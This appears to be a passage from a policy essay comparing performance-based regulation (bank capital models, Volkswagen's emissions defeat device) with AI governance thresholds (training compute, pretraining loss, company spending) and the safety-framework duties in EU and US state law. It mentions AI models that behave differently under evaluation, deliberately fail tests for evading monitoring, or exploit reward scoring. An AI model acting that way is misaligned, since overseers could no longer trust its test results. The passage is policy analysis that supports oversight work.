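For loans, this goes further than a floor, because a bank can no longer reduce its requirement by adjusting its model. But Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* notes that the proposal keeps models for trading risk and rejects the floor there, and that other countries may relax their own rules in response. Trading is where Begley and colleagues found under-reporting and where JPMorgan's model failed. The proposal replaces VaR with expected shortfall, which accounts for the size of losses on the worst days by averaging them, but the bank would still choose many of the assumptions behind it.

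Standard formulas have their own problems when nobody can measure the risk well. The proposal also applies a standard formula to operational risk, the risk of losses from events such as fraud and computer failures. Travis Hill chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the agencies behind the proposal, and he doubts that regulators can measure this risk accurately with a complex formula. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* reports that he asked for comments on using a simpler one.

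## Volkswagen and the diesel emissions test

An instrument can measure a car's exhaust pollution, whereas a bank's risk has to be estimated. American law set a fixed limit on that pollution. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2016 that exceeded the limit on the road, some by up to 40 times, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The cars passed the official test because their software could recognise it.

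The limit applied to nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form ozone. EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations* gives the standard for the Volkswagen Jetta as 0.07 grams a mile. The earlier standard for diesel cars was 1.25 grams a mile, although the two are not strictly comparable.

### The laboratory cycle

To sell a car model in the United States, a manufacturer has to test it and send the results to the EPA, which then issues a certificate. The car follows a fixed speed profile on a chassis dynamometer, which holds it still while its wheels turn. The main American profile, FTP-75, imitates a city trip with frequent stops and covers 11.04 miles in about 31 minutes. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that the profile and test conditions are public so that an independent party can run the test fairly. The manufacturer therefore also knows exactly what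 the car will have to do.

To prevent some abuse of this knowledge, the law prohibited "defeat devices", features that make emission controls less effective in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the car from damage. Manufacturers had to describe and justify every feature that adjusted the controls in response to speed, temperature or similar signals. But this relied on manufacturers being honest about their software, and Volkswagen left the defeat device out of its applications.

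### How the software recognised the test

Volkswagen admitted its reasons in the statement of facts attached to its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice. In 2006, managers realised they could not design a diesel that both met the new limit and attracted enough American buyers. Reducing NOx made the cars worse in other ways. For example, sending exhaust gas back through the engine reduces NOx but produces more soot, which strains the soot filter. Contag and colleagues cite a New York State complaint alleging that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, not the required 120,000. Some engineers objected to the software. At a meeting in November 2006, a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

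Contag and colleagues worked out how the device operated by analysing the engine software and technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. When the engine started, the software assumed that a test was under way. It then tracked the time *t* since the car had first exceeded a set speed, and the distance *d* it had travelled. The later versions stored a lower and an upper curve for each of up to seven test profiles. A given profile remained possible only while:

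lower curve at time *t* ≤ *d* ≤ upper curve at time *t*

If the car went outside these bounds even once, the software ruled out that profile for the rest of the trip. Once it had ruled out every profile, it switched the engine to its dirtier road settings. A car on a motorway at 60 miles an hour covers the 11 miles of FTP-75 in 11 minutes instead of 31, so the software could quickly rule out that test.

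Starting cars in test mode was the safer choice for Volkswagen. If the software mistook a road trip for a test, the car ran cleanly for longer than necessary, but treating a real test as ordinary driving could have exposed the company. However, the exhaust systems could not withstand long periods in test mode, and engineers suspected this was why parts began to fail in customers' cars in 2012. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode, and added a check for steering-wheel movement, because drivers do not turn the wheel during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars.

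A defeat device can be much simpler. In the early 1990s, General Motors programmed some Cadillacs to use a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, which pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. Official tests took place with the air conditioning off. Contag and colleagues also found that the Fiat 500X cleaned its NOx trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds. The European laboratory test lasted about 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had said that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test.

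### Three cars on the road

The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, paid West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on American roads. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the researchers fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state regulator, also tested two of the cars in its laboratory.

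| Car | NOx in the laboratory, as a multiple of the standard | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (Volkswagen) | About 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| B (Volkswagen) | About 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
| C (another manufacturer) | Not tested | At or below 1, except about 10 on a hilly rural route |

Cold engines usually emit more NOx. The laboratory test included a cold start and the road tests did not, so the Volkswagens should have had an advantage on the road. The third car showed that a diesel could meet the standard in ordinary city and motorway driving. A short road test could still have missed the problem. On a journey of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, car B averaged six times the standard, yet it met the standard on flat stretches of motorway with the cruise control on.

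Three cars were too few to support conclusions about diesels in general, and the measurements could not show why the Volkswagens did so badly. CARB and the EPA spent more than a year trying to find out, running more tests and asking Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults, and offered fixes that left the device in place. In January 2015 CARB also refused to certify the group's larger 3.0-litre diesels until Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees falsely assured CARB of this on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

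The regulators' power to refuse certificates eventually proved more effective than their questions. They threatened to keep Volkswagen's 2016 models off the market, and on 19 August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on a dynamometer. Volkswagen formally admitted using the device on 3 September. The EPA's first public notice, on 18 September, covered about 482,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines. The agency later added the 3.0-litre models, which emitted up to nine times the limit. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that Volkswagen said 11 million vehicles worldwide had the type of engine involved. About 8.5 million of them were in the European Union, according to Volkswagen's *Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) Decides on Recall for Affected EA 189*.

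### "The Law of the Test"

The EPA had already dealt with a similar case. In the 1990s, heavy truck engines had to pass a laboratory test at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. Manufacturers programmed their engines to pass the test, but to save fuel during long periods on the open road, which raised emissions. Coglianese and Nash (2017) use this case in *The Law of the Test* to examine performance standards in general.

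The truck engines emitted more than a million excess tons of NOx, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. Coglianese and Nash argue that the freedom a performance standard gives firms is also its weakness, because a firm can use it to find ways to pass the test instead of ways to reduce pollution. Passing the test is often cheaper, and it is easier when the firm knows the test in advance. In their summary, *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, they conclude that these rules can be only as effective as their tests.

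The manufacturers did not accept that they had cheated. An executive at the truck maker Mack complained in Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers’ 1998 Battle With EPA* that the industry was paying heavy penalties over a test procedure the EPA itself had set. The Independent Institute, a think tank critical of the EPA, adds that the agency had approved the engine controls and that its test simulated only city driving. The manufacturers settled in 1998, so no court decided whether their software was legal. If the manufacturers' account is right, their case supports Coglianese and Nash's argument more strongly than Volkswagen's does, because the engines would have defeated the purpose of the rule without breaking it.

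A product can pass a required test and still cause harm that its manufacturer didn't intend. Coglianese's essay in The Regulatory Review, *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015), gives the example of early American airbags. The required test used dummies the size of an average man, and manufacturers designed airbags that protected people of that size. These airbags killed children and smaller adults in minor accidents. Regulators later required tests with dummies of several sizes.

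One could object that Volkswagen simply committed fraud, which can defeat any kind of rule. The cars already had equipment for treating NOx, so a prescriptive rule requiring that equipment would not have stopped software from turning it down. Coglianese does not recommend giving up performance standards. He complains that regulators took years to notice a large violation, and learned of it only because a small non-profit had paid for road tests.

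### Repairs to the test

The most direct fix is to test cars on the road, where the route and traffic vary and software cannot simply match a published speed profile. Before the scandal, a European Commission working group was already adding road tests to the approval process. Its members supplied most of the data for ICCT (2014), which analysed 97 road trips by 15 diesel cars. Road test results are harder to compare, however, because emissions can vary widely with the route, and Car B's ranged from 5 to 20 times the standard.

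The range of conditions for road tests is also published. According to the German science news service idw, European rules permit road tests at temperatures down to −7°C, and laboratories now measure emissions at 14°C as well as 23°C. A manufacturer could still design a car that pollutes more at −10°C, but this would save it much less than a defeat device that operated on nearly every trip.

Checking cars after sale helps only if the check differs from the original test. American manufacturers already had to test cars in use, but they did so in the laboratory, where the software could recognise the test cycle. In September 2015 the EPA said it would start screening for defeat devices. Volkswagen's settlement required it to test cars in use with the same kind of portable equipment that had exposed the company's cheating.

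Regulators could also inspect the software. Contag and colleagues wrote a program to search for Volkswagen's curves and found a potential defeat device in 406 of 926 versions of engine software. But the Fiat did not use those curves, so a search for them would have missed its timer. Levchenko, one of the researchers, still thinks such methods are necessary. "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore," he said in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*.

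*Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, from the U.S. Department of Justice, lists a $2.8 billion criminal fine, $1.5 billion in civil settlements, and earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion over the cars and their pollution. Together these come to about $34,000 for each affected car in the United States. Volkswagen also had to accept an independent compliance monitor for three years, which added a management-based requirement to a rule that had been about results. One former engineer, Oliver Schmidt, was sentenced to seven years in prison. Fortune (2018) noted that Volkswagen had not faced huge penalties in Europe, where it had sold far more of the cars.

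A penalty deters a firm only to the extent that the firm expects to be caught. Volkswagen's engineers began designing their device only eight years after the truck engine settlement, which Transport Topics values at $1.3 billion. In April 2014 employees presented a senior manager with the potential fines, and the company continued to hide the device for more than a year. Cheap, independent road tests probably deter firms more than larger fines would, because they raise the chance of detection.

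### Whether emissions fell

Before the scandal, European limits had done little to reduce diesel NOx emissions on the road. ICCT's *Determination of Real-World Emissions from Passenger Vehicles Using Remote Sensing Data* (2018), which used roadside instruments to measure the exhaust of passing cars, found almost no reduction in diesel NOx between the Euro 2 and Euro 5 standards, although each standard was meant to be stricter than the last. This was true of diesels generally, so Volkswagen's device cannot fully explain it. Temperature is another part of the explanation. In *Strong Temperature Dependence for Light-Duty Diesel Vehicle NOx Emissions*, Grange, Farren and colleagues (2019) measured 300,000 vehicles in Britain and found that diesel emissions depended heavily on air temperature, an effect that tests in a warm laboratory do not show.

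Roadside measurements of about 23,000 Euro 5 diesels in Britain between 2012 and 2018 show a fall in emissions from the affected Volkswagens after the scandal that other makes did not share. This is good evidence that the company's repairs worked, since weather and traffic would have affected every make.

Most diesels built to the next standard, Euro 6, also emit substantially less NOx on British roads. Road testing probably accounts for some of the improvement, but Euro 6 took effect in September 2014, before road tests were required for approval, so the stricter standard and better technology must account for some of it too. *Diesel Emission Controls Work…Which Is Why They Are Under Attack* (Cooke, 2026) credits the rules that followed the truck engine scandal with large reductions in soot and NOx from American trucks. Cooke works for an advocacy group, the Union of Concerned Scientists,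 and warns that the EPA is now attacking the technology behind those reductions.

### Cheating by design and without design

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to pass a test, but AI models may behave differently when they detect an evaluation even if no one intended them to. Cars offer no close precedent for unintended behaviour of this kind. The nearest is a diesel that pollutes more in cold weather, but it responds to the temperature rather than the test, so a laboratory can reproduce the problem by cooling the room.

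This difference affects which remedies would work. Volkswagen's deception left emails and objections from engineers, and it ended when an employee who knew told a regulator. If nobody at a firm knows that its product behaves differently under test, no one can report it, and a penalty for lying gives the firm no reason to look. Measuring the product in ordinary use could still reveal the change in behavior if the harm is frequent enough to measure and mild enough to risk letting it happen.

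## Training compute and pretraining loss as regulatory thresholds

Training compute is attractive as a regulatory threshold because a developer can count the operations in a training run without testing the finished model. A model therefore cannot change the count by behaving differently under test, the way Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. But the operations themselves are harmless. The count is a proxy for what the finished model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation.

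### How developers estimate compute

For pretraining, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments the model learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

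A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations to train, just under the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Post-training could push it over. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler write in *Training Compute Thresholds* that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, but they knew of a case where it added about 14%. A 14% increase would bring this model to about 1.03 × 10^25.

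Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the European threshold.

One can also estimate training compute from the hardware. In Heim and Koessler's example, an NVIDIA A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so 10,000 of them would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25. In practice they would perhaps take two or three times as long, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Anyone using this method has to estimate that idle time, and honest estimates can differ.

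Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard method for measuring training compute. They do not think the details matter much while the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. That seems right for judging whether a model is roughly at the frontier, but the choice of method could change the legal status of a model 10% below a threshold.

### The thresholds in force

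Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission if training its model takes more than 10^25 operations. The company can then argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of users and its results on capability tests. According to a recital in the Act, the compute total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training text that another model writes.

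The American threshold of 10^26 first appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. California then put the same number into its law. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, also exceeds $500 million. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws, as the Carnegie Endowment notes in *Trust but Verify* (2026).

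### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler begin with scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between a model's training compute and how well it predicts text. Models that predict text better tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals.

Training compute can serve as a first filter because it is known roughly before training starts, since the developer has to book the chips. Capability evaluations and user counts track danger more closely, but evaluations require a trained model, and the number of users is unknown until release. The company that supplies the chips can also check the compute total without seeing the model or any trade secrets. Because compute tracks the cost of training, a compute threshold spares small firms.

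Heim and Koessler also think the compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute normally gets a weaker and less dangerous model. Factories in Massachusetts, by contrast, could drop below a chemical's reporting threshold without reducing their releases.

The final choice of safeguards would depend on later evaluations, not on compute. A government could require some precautions as soon as a model crosses the threshold, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

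By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions that set the scope of the state's frontier AI law. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they will be in scope, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on all three criteria. It does poorly on a fourth, which is whether the definitions still identify models at the frontier.

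### Capability that the count misses

When European officials drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, in an essay written with members of a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Since then, developers have turned to methods that give more capability per operation or that use compute that is not usually counted.

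The clearest example is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from it. o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on hard competition mathematics, up from 50%. The extra training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have changed the scores very little.

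Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because post-training used so little. That advice is now outdated. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 10% of pretraining compute catches up in a few months, after which growth has to slow because developers run out of chips. The European and Californian counts both include fine-tuning, which was the better choice, but they add the operations together as though each contributed equally.

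The compute used in distillation is harder to count. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and then trains a smaller "student" to imitate its outputs. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, the student kept 97% of the teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. If a regulator counts only the student's training, a developer could use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a teacher and release a student that took 10^25. The teacher would still bring that developer into scope in California, but a company that distils another company's model would not have trained a teacher.

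Synthetic data raises the same problem. Generating it took about a quarter of the pretraining budget for Microsoft's phi-4, an unusually high share. The European recital covers synthetic data, but California's definition does not mention it. Developers also train separate reward models to grade outputs during reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI finds that current rules do not count this work.

The thresholds also leave out the compute a model uses after training. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce a token. If it writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, it uses about 10^16 operations on one question. Access to a web browser or a coding environment also makes a model more capable without further training.

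California's definitions have another gap. All of a model's training counts towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, but a "frontier developer" is someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute on the model. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second spends 2 × 10^25 improving it, the improved model passes the threshold at 1.1 × 10^26, yet on a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer. The wording is sensible because, without it, anyone who slightly adjusted a very large open-weight model could become a frontier developer. But two affiliated companies might be able to split a training run this way, because only the revenue test mentions affiliates.

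### How fast a fixed threshold erodes

Even if the law closed these gaps by counting and weighing all compute properly, a fixed threshold would still become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to achieve the same training results with less compute.

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a given capability takes C operations today, then after *t* years it takes:

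C ÷ 6^*t*

The table applies this to a model that starts exactly at the American threshold. The last column shows how much compute the original methods would need to match a later run of 10^26 operations.

| Years later | Operations needed for the same capability | What a run of 10^26 is worth in the original methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^27 |

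After one year, a developer can match the original model with a sixth of the compute that triggers the American laws. After about 15 months, it can do so while staying under the European threshold too. California's governor signed the state's law in September 2025, about 15 months before the deadline for its first review. At this rate, the compute needed for a given capability will have fallen about ninefold between the signing and that deadline. The review only produces a recommendation to the legislature.

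The exact rate is uncertain. If efficiency improved threefold a year instead, the same capability would still take 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, just above the European threshold. Efficiency gains also don't bring every model below a threshold, because leading developers usually use the saved compute to train more capable models. So the number of models above a threshold can grow while dangerous models also accumulate below it.

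On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. Some of the models below 10^26 advanced the frontier of capability. The totals include reinforcement learning, as an Anthropic co-founder clarified in a post cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

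This means that some of the most capable systems in the world now fall below 10^26, the threshold lawmakers chose to identify them. It also qualifies Heim and Koessler's claim that outsiders can verify compute, because outside researchers had been getting the figures wrong. A cloud provider or an auditor with access to the records can verify them.

The effect on which *companies* the laws cover is smaller, because one large model may be enough to bring a developer into scope. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, and guesses that Anthropic's largest ones used more than 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer under California law. The definition covers anyone who "has trained" such a model, so the company would stay in scope even if all its later models were smaller.

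A law that covers a company does not necessarily cover all of its models. California requires a developer's framework to apply to its frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could therefore be legally required to follow its framework for its largest model but not for a smaller model that is nearly as capable. Many companies will apply the same procedures to both anyway, but coverage of the smaller model then depends on their goodwill.

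California would benefit from a rule like one in Massachusetts, which requires a factory that passes the federal threshold for one chemical to report its other listed chemicals at a lower threshold. California could keep 10^26 operations of training compute as the threshold for covering a company, and then cover all of that company's models above, say, 10^24.

A developer with no model above the threshold is entirely exempt. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, whose models at the time fell below California's threshold, although US government tests found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than comparable American models. (Hijacking means taking control of a model through instructions hidden in its input, and jailbreaking means getting it to ignore its safety training.) These vulnerabilities also have little to do with compute.

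Lowering the threshold would restore some of the lost coverage. Heim and Koessler worry that a low threshold burdens smaller developers as computing gets cheaper, and say regulators might one day want to raise it if models just above it prove harmless. In California, the revenue test already protects small companies from the heaviest duties, so lowering the state's threshold to 10^25 would harm them less than it would under a law that relied on compute alone. The state may also go much further, since in November 2026 the Governor of California announced recommendations that include baseline standards for all AI companies (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

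### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

Better algorithms weaken a pretraining loss threshold less than a compute threshold, because loss measures the result of training rather than the resources used. If a developer trains a model with the same compute but a more efficient algorithm, the loss falls.

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average, over a body of text that the model has not seen, of:

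−ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. Loss can also be expressed as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.99 is a perplexity of about 2.7, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.76 is a perplexity of about 2.1.

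*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives OpenAI's own loss figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. The company measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, an article in The Rupture Brief (2026).

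Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. That uncertainty is a large part of the argument for a limit on loss. Developers can only test for dangers they have thought of, but they can take loss as some warning that a model may have new abilities of any kind. Pachocki also expects models to get better at recognising tests.

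The first of Pachocki's common limits would hold until developers reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and further limits would follow. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage that gives one possible milestone, a successor to the tools that currently monitor a model's written reasoning.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit mainly because it does not reflect reinforcement learning. His figures include Anthropic's index of overall capability. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists these examples.

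| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

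Pretraining loss still has some value as a threshold despite these comparisons. GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, beat GPT-4o by 10 points even without the reasoning training that o3 had. Lower loss probably makes a model more capable when post-training is the same. How well a limit on loss would work depends on whether post-training will eventually stall without better pretraining. If it will, the limit restrains both. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are unsure, but find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

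Kaplan adds that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to exploit mistakes in how its outputs are scored.

Pretraining loss is also easy to manipulate, since it depends on the training mix and the format of the test. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example, in which a developer builds a model that never produces the letter Z. Because the model gives Z a probability of zero, its loss is infinite on any test that contains one, even if the model is extremely capable in every other way. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and run extra training to bring out any abilities the developer has hidden. A legitimate change to training could also raise the loss, and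 even a competent auditor might then struggle to tell whether the developer had cheated.

Losses are also hard to compare across companies. Each developer measures loss on its own code, so Kaplan warns that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75. Under a rule that made companies stop when loss fell below 0.80, only the second would have to.

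This problem looks solvable. Developers could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test, but it would have to keep the test secret and get access to each developer's unreleased models. OpenAI's proposal does not name a third party, so each company would calculate its own score until one takes on the job. German banks underestimated their borrowers' risk of default when they calculated it themselves. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

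While a limit holds, developers will also keep discovering better pretraining methods that they cannot fully use. Progress could then jump quickly if someone leaks or steals those methods, or if one company abandons the limit. Larsen and colleagues respond that nearly every way of slowing AI has this drawback, and that a temporary delay still provides more time. They support the proposal, with a reasonable third party as judge, but prefer a version that also restricts research on better algorithms.

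Kaplan would instead track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research together. A developer could not satisfy limits on all three just by moving compute from one stage of training to another. But the ability to evade monitoring and the speedup of AI research are much harder to measure than loss, and models have the most incentive to fail tests for evasion on purpose.

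### Regulating the company by its spending

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) to place duties on the company instead of the model, and to use a measure such as annual spending on AI research and development to decide which companies to cover. Ball has since moved to OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify*.

Much of the risk comes from the company as a whole. How well it protects its models from theft, or supervises the AI that its own researchers use, does not depend on whether one training run passed a compute threshold. A threshold based on company spending would also cover most of what the compute count leaves out, such as teacher models, synthetic data, reward models and failed experiments. A developer that moved its budget from pretraining to reinforcement learning would stay in scope. Epoch AI also suggests regulating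 organisations as one way to avoid arguments over which operations to count.

Spending also meets the criteria in California's law fairly well. A company knows what it spent last year before it starts its next model, and accountants can verify the figure. California's $500 million revenue test already applies to the company, but revenue is a poor guide to what a company is building. A start-up that raised $3 billion for research and sold nothing would avoid the heavier duties, however powerful its models were.

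The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, includes a broader set of company tests: more than $500 million in yearly AI research and development spending, more than $1 billion raised for AI, a valuation above $10 billion, and more than 500 AI employees, alongside the threshold of 10^26 operations. It also has a separate requirement about the capability of the company's systems.

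A spending threshold seems to need an added requirement about what the company is developing, because spending alone is a poor guide to that. A carmaker could spend $500 million a year on self-driving software, and a bank could spend it on detecting fraud, without coming near a general-purpose model. If only spending on general-purpose AI counts, officials have to decide how to treat a chip team or a data centre that serves several products, and the company has a reason to assign costs to categories that don't count. Tax authorities already deal with similar disputes over research credits, so the problem is manageable, but it complicates a spending test. The law would also have to combine the spending of affiliates, or a developer could divide itself into smaller companies to stay below the threshold.

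A harder problem is that a spending threshold also becomes less effective over time. If a capability costs $500 million to develop today and the cost falls sixfold a year, the rate given by Ho and colleagues, it will cost about $83 million after one year and $14 million after two, even if chip prices don't fall. The leading developers would remain in scope because they keep spending, but a follower could reach the same capability on a budget far below the threshold. An American state may also have no way to inspect foreign companies' accounts.

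A spending test therefore works best for risks that appear first at the richest companies. Neither a spending test nor a compute threshold does much about a cheaply trained model that reproduces a dangerous capability leading models had a year earlier. The European power to designate individual models could cover such a model, if officials learn about it early enough to act.

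## Safety-framework duties in European and American state law

Compute and revenue tests determine which AI developers a law covers. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union impose similar main duties on covered developers, which must write a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. These duties are management-based because each developer chooses its own capability thresholds and safeguards. The laws differ most in whether an official can object to those choices.

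### The American state laws

California's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. The developer must explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards follow from its test results, and how it reviews the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must cover outside assessors, industry standards, updates to the framework, incidents, internal governance and the security of model weights, the parameters that someone would need to copy the model. It must also address risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

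SB 53 does not set these thresholds or safeguards itself. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and instead has developers explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. On a literal reading, a company that uses no outside assessors could comply by saying so.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, autonomously carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime, or evading its developer's or user's control.

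Developers must publish their frameworks and review them every year. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and details that would weaken security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

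The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to publish or report what the law requires, or makes a materially false statement about its risks. The company writes the plan and officials can then hold it to that plan, as with a food processor's hazard plan.

DLA Piper (2026) finds the New York and Illinois laws very similar to California's in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires audits. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, adds that New York requires more detailed frameworks than California does. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It omits the audits and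 whistleblower protections in earlier drafts (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, 2026), but it charges large developers for the cost of oversight.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
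| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general and the financial services department, for different duties | Attorney general |

In Illinois, the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied or materially deviated, and examine the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer also sends both documents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety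 Measures Act*.

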